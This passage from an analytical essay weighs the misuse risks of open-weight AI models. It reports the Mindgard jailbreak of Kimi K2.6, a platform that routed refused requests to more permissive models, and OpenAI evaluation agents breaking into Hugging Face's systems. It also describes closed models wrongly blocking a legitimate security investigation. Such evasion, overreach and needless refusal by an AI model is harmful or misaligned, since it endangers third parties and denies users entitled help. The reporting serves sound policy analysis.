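An experiment would be more convincing. A hub such as Hugging Face could show independent safety scores to a random half of its visitors and compare which models the two halves download. If 10 percent of visitors normally choose a badly rated model, the hub would need about 13,500 people in each half to reliably detect a fall to 9 percent. A hosting service could do the same with paying customers and also vary prices to find out how much more they would pay for a safer model.

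Either experiment would need separate results for companies and individuals. If the scores led businesses to avoid a model but led people who dislike refusals to seek it out, the average might not change.

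## Cases of misuse, withdrawal and response

Company statements and news reports sometimes reveal why a developer changed a model or took one down, which usage figures can't show. In the best-documented cases, the pressure to reduce harm came mostly from governments, payment companies, child-protection groups and the developers themselves. In the clearest case of users pushing a developer to change a model, they wanted a weaker filter.

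### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Until then, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot still controlled it. In an assessment published on 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. According to The Decoder, AISI also warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

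Moonshot published the weights on schedule, although the institutes had published an official finding of weak safeguards four days before the deadline. The institutes had no power to stop the release and their assessment made no recommendation about it, so the case is not evidence that Moonshot ignored a request.

The licence gave Moonshot some control over businesses but little over misuse, because anyone planning an attack would ignore it. According to TechInformed, companies that sell access to the model on a large scale need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must display its branding. These conditions do not apply to internal use, in which third parties have no access to the model or its outputs.

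Within two weeks, the model was also available without Moonshot's filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model twice, once on Moonshot's service with its filter running and once through another company that served the official weights with no such filter.

Users reacted mainly to what the model could do. Within a day of its launch, it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China, and demand soon exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity. These reports give no sign that customers asked for stronger safeguards.

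Moonshot did not respond publicly to an outside report about another of its models. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 by interfering with its system instructions, the standing text that sets how a model should behave, and convincing it that it was in a safe test environment. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the model then gave instructions for making bombs and the nerve agent sarin. It refused some requests, such as planning a bombing, so it wrote a jailbreak for a second assistant with fewer limits. Mindgard said the process took a week and that Moonshot never replied to its warning. Moonshot did not reply to CBS News either.

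Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from alarming results. The news report does not say whether anyone checked that the instructions would work. Even if Moonshot had replied the same day, it could have fixed only its own service and future versions.

### A successor trained on less hacking material

Moonshot changed a model because of its potential for misuse. In October 2026, it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error. The company did not want to publish weights that would push the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability any further, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It published the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro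 model weights*, 2026).

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. The scores below come from two reports of its figures, kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, in Russian, and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, in Chinese:

| Model | Score on Moonshot's cyber test |
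|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with hacking material removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with hacking material included | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the new model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. The filtering took fewer than 10 points off a gain that would otherwise have been about 57. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from general training, which fits the earlier point that hacking skill overlaps with ordinary programming skill. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures.

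In the other cyber result in Moonshot's tables, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 percent on ExploitBench. The British and American institutes had measured 32 percent for Kimi K3 in July, when the leading American models averaged 76 percent. If the two sets of tests are comparable, the deliberately weakened model was roughly as good at writing exploits in November as the best closed models had been less than four months earlier.

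Moonshot's stated aim also allows more dangerous releases over time, because a model extends the "absolute frontier" only if it can do something no existing model can, and closed models keep advancing it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench in the same table, so Moonshot could publish a considerably better hacking model without breaking its promise. That model would still help criminals who cannot get past OpenAI's filters.

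Moonshot's reasons for filtering the data are unclear. Users were not leaving, so the usual market argument doesn't explain it. The company faced possible American sanctions, and a week before the announcement China had proposed its own export controls on AI tools that write malware or search for software flaws. That proposal probably came too late to affect the training, though Moonshot may have known about it in advance. The company may also have been worried about what its model could do. The filtering reduced the model's ability to harm third parties only slightly, but it is the clearest case here of an open-weight developer making such a reduction.

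The model's size also gives some protection. According to IT之家, the full file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, and even a version compressed to 4 bits per weight needs about 1.4 terabytes. An individual with one graphics card can't run it, but a criminal group can rent the hardware.

### How governments reacted to Chinese models

After Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including through sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By mid-October it had neither banned the models nor put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower proposals in Congress.

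One bill, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. A section of the Senate's proposed defence budget law would impose similar limits on the Defense Department. It names ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (listed as Zhipu), and covers models derived from theirs by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. Neither proposal had become law.

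These rules would put commercial pressure on downstream firms. An American company that built a product on Kimi K3 might have to replace the model before selling the product to the government. Zhou expects that some contractors would avoid Chinese models altogether to be safe.

The rules would do much less to make models safer, because they exclude models by the developer's nationality. American agencies still couldn't use Moonshot's next model if the company trained it to refuse more requests, but they could keep using an American model with weak safeguards. An evaluation that any developer could pass or fail would give all of them a reason to improve. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls for better evidence about the risks and direct measures to hold back China's AI developers. It argues against both a ban and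 inaction.

A wider ban would also miss most potential attackers. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) points out that everyone outside the United States could still download the models. It adds that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage and could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing.

The administration's most concrete step was a rule, issued on 16 November, on remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries' data centres. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences. The rule might slow the training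 of future models, but it has no effect on copies of Kimi K3 or other models that people already have.

China's position is also mixed. In a speech in Shanghai the day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source but also warned about AI. The draft export controls would be a bigger change if they applied to published weights, since uploading them to an American website could then count as an export. The draft was still open for public comment in late October.

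A government can restrict access to a closed model in ways it can't once a model's weights are published. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreigners, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The withdrawal worked, but it also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. A firm running an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't face that risk, which is one reason the signatories of the July letter warn against relying on a few closed suppliers.

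### Decisions by OpenAI and DeepSeek

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety testing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could not take the weights back once they were released. OpenAI finished the worst-case study described earlier, concluded that the model would add little to existing dangers, and released it on 5 August.

No regulator, customer or host had required the delay. OpenAI's written policy on severe risks, its concern for its reputation and its income from closed models may help to explain why it was willing to wait a few weeks. A startup that depends on publicity from each release might be unwilling to wait.

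*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) criticises the decision for relying on OpenAI's own framework without external oversight. OpenAI asked METR to review its method, but METR couldn't have blocked the release. The paper also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. OpenAI does not seem to have lost many users because of the delay, since gpt-oss was widely downloaded. But the delay didn't persuade competitors to test their models in the same way, and hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed soon appeared.

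DeepSeek improved its safety reporting once, after criticism from peer reviewers. Its first paper on R1, published in January 2025, had no safety evaluation. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* that September, included one and warned that people could jailbreak the model or fine-tune away its protections. *Nature*'s news team reported that DeepSeek had added details about safety in response to the reviewers.

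This happened about two weeks before CAISI's critical report, so it was not a response to it. It is also weak evidence of a lasting change. Casper and colleagues' survey, which ended the following month, found that DeepSeek still mentioned none of the safeguards or tests it covered. The reviewers had influence because DeepSeek wanted a paper in *Nature*, but DeepSeek can release a new model without a journal's approval. The better reporting also did not change the R1 files.

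### Stable Diffusion 2

Users had a more visible effect on Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that generate images from written descriptions. Its developer, Stability AI, released version 2.0 in November 2022 after using an automatic filter to remove sexual images from the training data. Many users objected, and *The Verge* reported complaints that the model was worse at producing nudity and at imitating particular artists. A new component for interpreting the written descriptions, rather than the filter, caused the change in artistic styles.

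Stability AI released version 2.1 about two weeks later with a less strict filter. The company said that it had listened to its users, and that the first filter had removed too many ordinary pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing them. The new filter still targeted adult content.

This is direct evidence that pressure from users can change an open-weight model quickly, but here it weakened a safeguard. Some users objected because the filter discarded harmless photographs and made the product worse, so it would be unfair to conclude that they all wanted pornography. The complaints do not show how many people would have accepted a more accurate filter.

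Openness also weakened Stability AI's position because the company had to compete with earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, which people could still use and modify without the new filter. Many users stayed with version 1.5.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The training data behind these models caused a more serious problem. Developers trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, a public list, compiled by the German nonprofit LAION, of more than 5 billion links to captioned online images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to child sexual abuse material. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and child-protection specialists confirmed many of the matches.

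LAION took the dataset offline at once. It then worked with organisations including the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that removes abuse images from the internet, to clean the dataset, and published the new version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION said it had removed 2,236 links, some of which no longer worked.

The LAION case is the strongest in this section for the claim that openness exposes harm. Thiel could search the data because LAION had published it, and LAION could fix the list once he reported the problem. But the benefit came from open data, which most open-weight releases don't include.

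Legal and social pressure also worked unusually well, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries and almost nobody defends them. That makes the case a poor guide to harms people disagree about, such as those from a model that helps with hacking.

The repair did not change models that developers had already trained on the old data. Thiel had recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway, which had published that version, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after his report. It described the removal as routine retirement of an old model. Other people had copies, and a copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under a different account.

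### Hosts and payment companies

Hugging Face has sometimes removed a model itself. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on years of posts from a 4chan message board known for racist abuse, let it post there and uploaded it to the hub. AI researchers protested, and Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads. The removal made the model harder for casual users to find and showed what the hub would not host, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, which continued to circulate elsewhere.

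Payment companies put stronger pressure on Civitai, a hub for image models. Its users had shared thousands of small add-ons that make an image model reproduce a particular person's face, often a female celebrity's. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, but users could make them on their own computers by combining an add-on with a pornographic model.

Journalists had criticised this for years. In April 2025, under pressure from its payment providers, Civitai tightened its rules on extreme sexual content, but its card processor still stopped serving it in May. A few days later, Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people. *404 Media* reported that Civitai told users the change was a condition of talks with new payment partners, and it also cited new laws on such images.

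This change protected people whose likenesses had been misused, but they were not Civitai's customers and could not have forced it by leaving. Payment companies could, because Civitai needed their services to earn money. These companies have their own reasons to avoid a business linked to sexual abuse, including legal risk and bad publicity.

Pressure from payment companies may also force out legal material that embarrasses them, because they answer to their own lawyers and customers, and users have little chance to appeal. This pressure fails when no money changes hands. *404 Media* reported in July 2025 that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models of real people to Hugging Face, where anyone could download them for free.

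### Recorded misuse of closed models

The most detailed public records of AI misuse concern closed models. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described selected operations from the previous eight months in more detail.

One operation, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until the product could no longer detect it. In another operation, suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group collected passwords and access keys from 1.8 million Android apps. Attackers also used a stolen access key for about three weeks to run Claude at another organisation's expense.

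These people used a closed model even though its provider could catch them. That supports the argument that an open release adds little to what capable attackers can already do. But the evidence is one-sided because Anthropic can see only the attackers who used Claude, not any who switched to an open-weight model to avoid detection.

The same report describes five biological cases, including work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and on making toxins more potent. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The research could also help people develop vaccines or spot a dangerous natural strain. These cases are more accurately described as possible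 misuse than as attempts to make weapons.

Monitoring allowed Anthropic to find these cases and respond. In one 30-day period, it identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts in the five cases, used the findings to improve its safeguards and shared some of them with governments and other AI companies. The developer of a downloaded model could not have done any of this because it would not have known about the work.

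Monitoring failed to prevent some of the misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that the bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher away from its most capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones.

In the chikungunya case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application linked to a military research institute. The request came through another company's platform, which hid the user's location and, when Claude refused a request, automatically sent it to models with more permissive safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator came back under new identities. Singh does not identify the other models, so they may have been open or closed. Either way, the protection depended on the most permissive model the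 platform could reach.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on contractor conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The gap doesn't show that any of them misused it, but it does show that a closed provider can miss misuse in traffic its filters don't cover.

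### Why misuse of open models is undercounted

The long list of Claude cases does not mean that people misuse Claude more than open-weight models. The number of recorded cases depends on how often somebody notices:

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that someone detects and reports each one

Nobody can tell from the public record whether people misuse open or closed models more, because the true detection rates are unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed provider detects and reports one misuse in five, while for open models on home computers only one in 200 is detected and reported. Then 100 recorded cases for the closed model would mean 500 actual cases, and 5 recorded cases for the open models would mean 1,000.

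Misuse of a model on a home computer is discovered only if someone finds evidence of it, such as on a seized computer, in a crime forum or in malicious software that contains the instructions to the model. Companies that host open-weight models can monitor their own customers, but a customer they ban can move to another host or download the model.

Child sexual abuse images are the main exception, because the images themselves are illegal and offenders share them. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) examined 11,108 AI-generated images from a single dark-web forum and judged nearly 3,000 of them to be criminal under British law. It reported that offenders relied mainly on open image models such as Stable Diffusion. In the United States, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man in 2024 with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. They found him because Instagram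 had reported his account, and he would probably have gone undetected if he had not shared the images.

Fraudulent emails and malicious code carry no such label, so victims usually cannot tell whether a person, Claude or a copy of Qwen with its safeguards removed wrote them. The public record therefore provides much better evidence that open models have contributed to image-based abuse than it does about whether they have contributed to fraud and hacking.

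Records of closed models can mislead in the other direction. Some of the 35 research efforts that Anthropic reported may be legitimate science rather than misuse. The company chose which cases to publish and described them as its most notable, not as a typical sample. It also sells monitored access, which gives it a reason to publicise what monitoring catches. Still, a company that reports misuse of its own product accepts some bad publicity, and a rival that discloses nothing may wrongly look safer.

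### Hugging Face's defence in July 2026

The strongest documented case for open weights in defence involves an attack by closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse malicious commands and reverse-engineer the methods behind them.

Hugging Face first tried leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News reports that these models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used open-weight models, and said in a blog post that one was Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

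Hugging Face could install GLM-5.2 without asking anyone for an exception. Running a model on its own machines would also have let the company avoid sending an outside provider evidence that might contain passwords or customer data.

GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks. This lack of refusals helped Hugging Face, but it also makes the model attractive to attackers, because a model that will analyze an attack for anyone will also help build one. Training it to refuse such work would have made it less useful in this investigation. Attackers and defenders can both remove the refusals, but a defender may not have time to do so during an incident.

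The evidence comes mainly from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models and which chose to publicise the models' role in the investigation. The reports don't state how much faster the work went, or whether an older open-weight model would have done as well. They show that open weights were useful when closed services refused, but not that Hugging Face needed the most capable open model available.

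A closed provider could also solve part of the problem by approving known security teams in advance and relaxing its filters for them. Hugging Face, a large and well-known company, would probably qualify. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software might not, or might apply only after an attack had begun.
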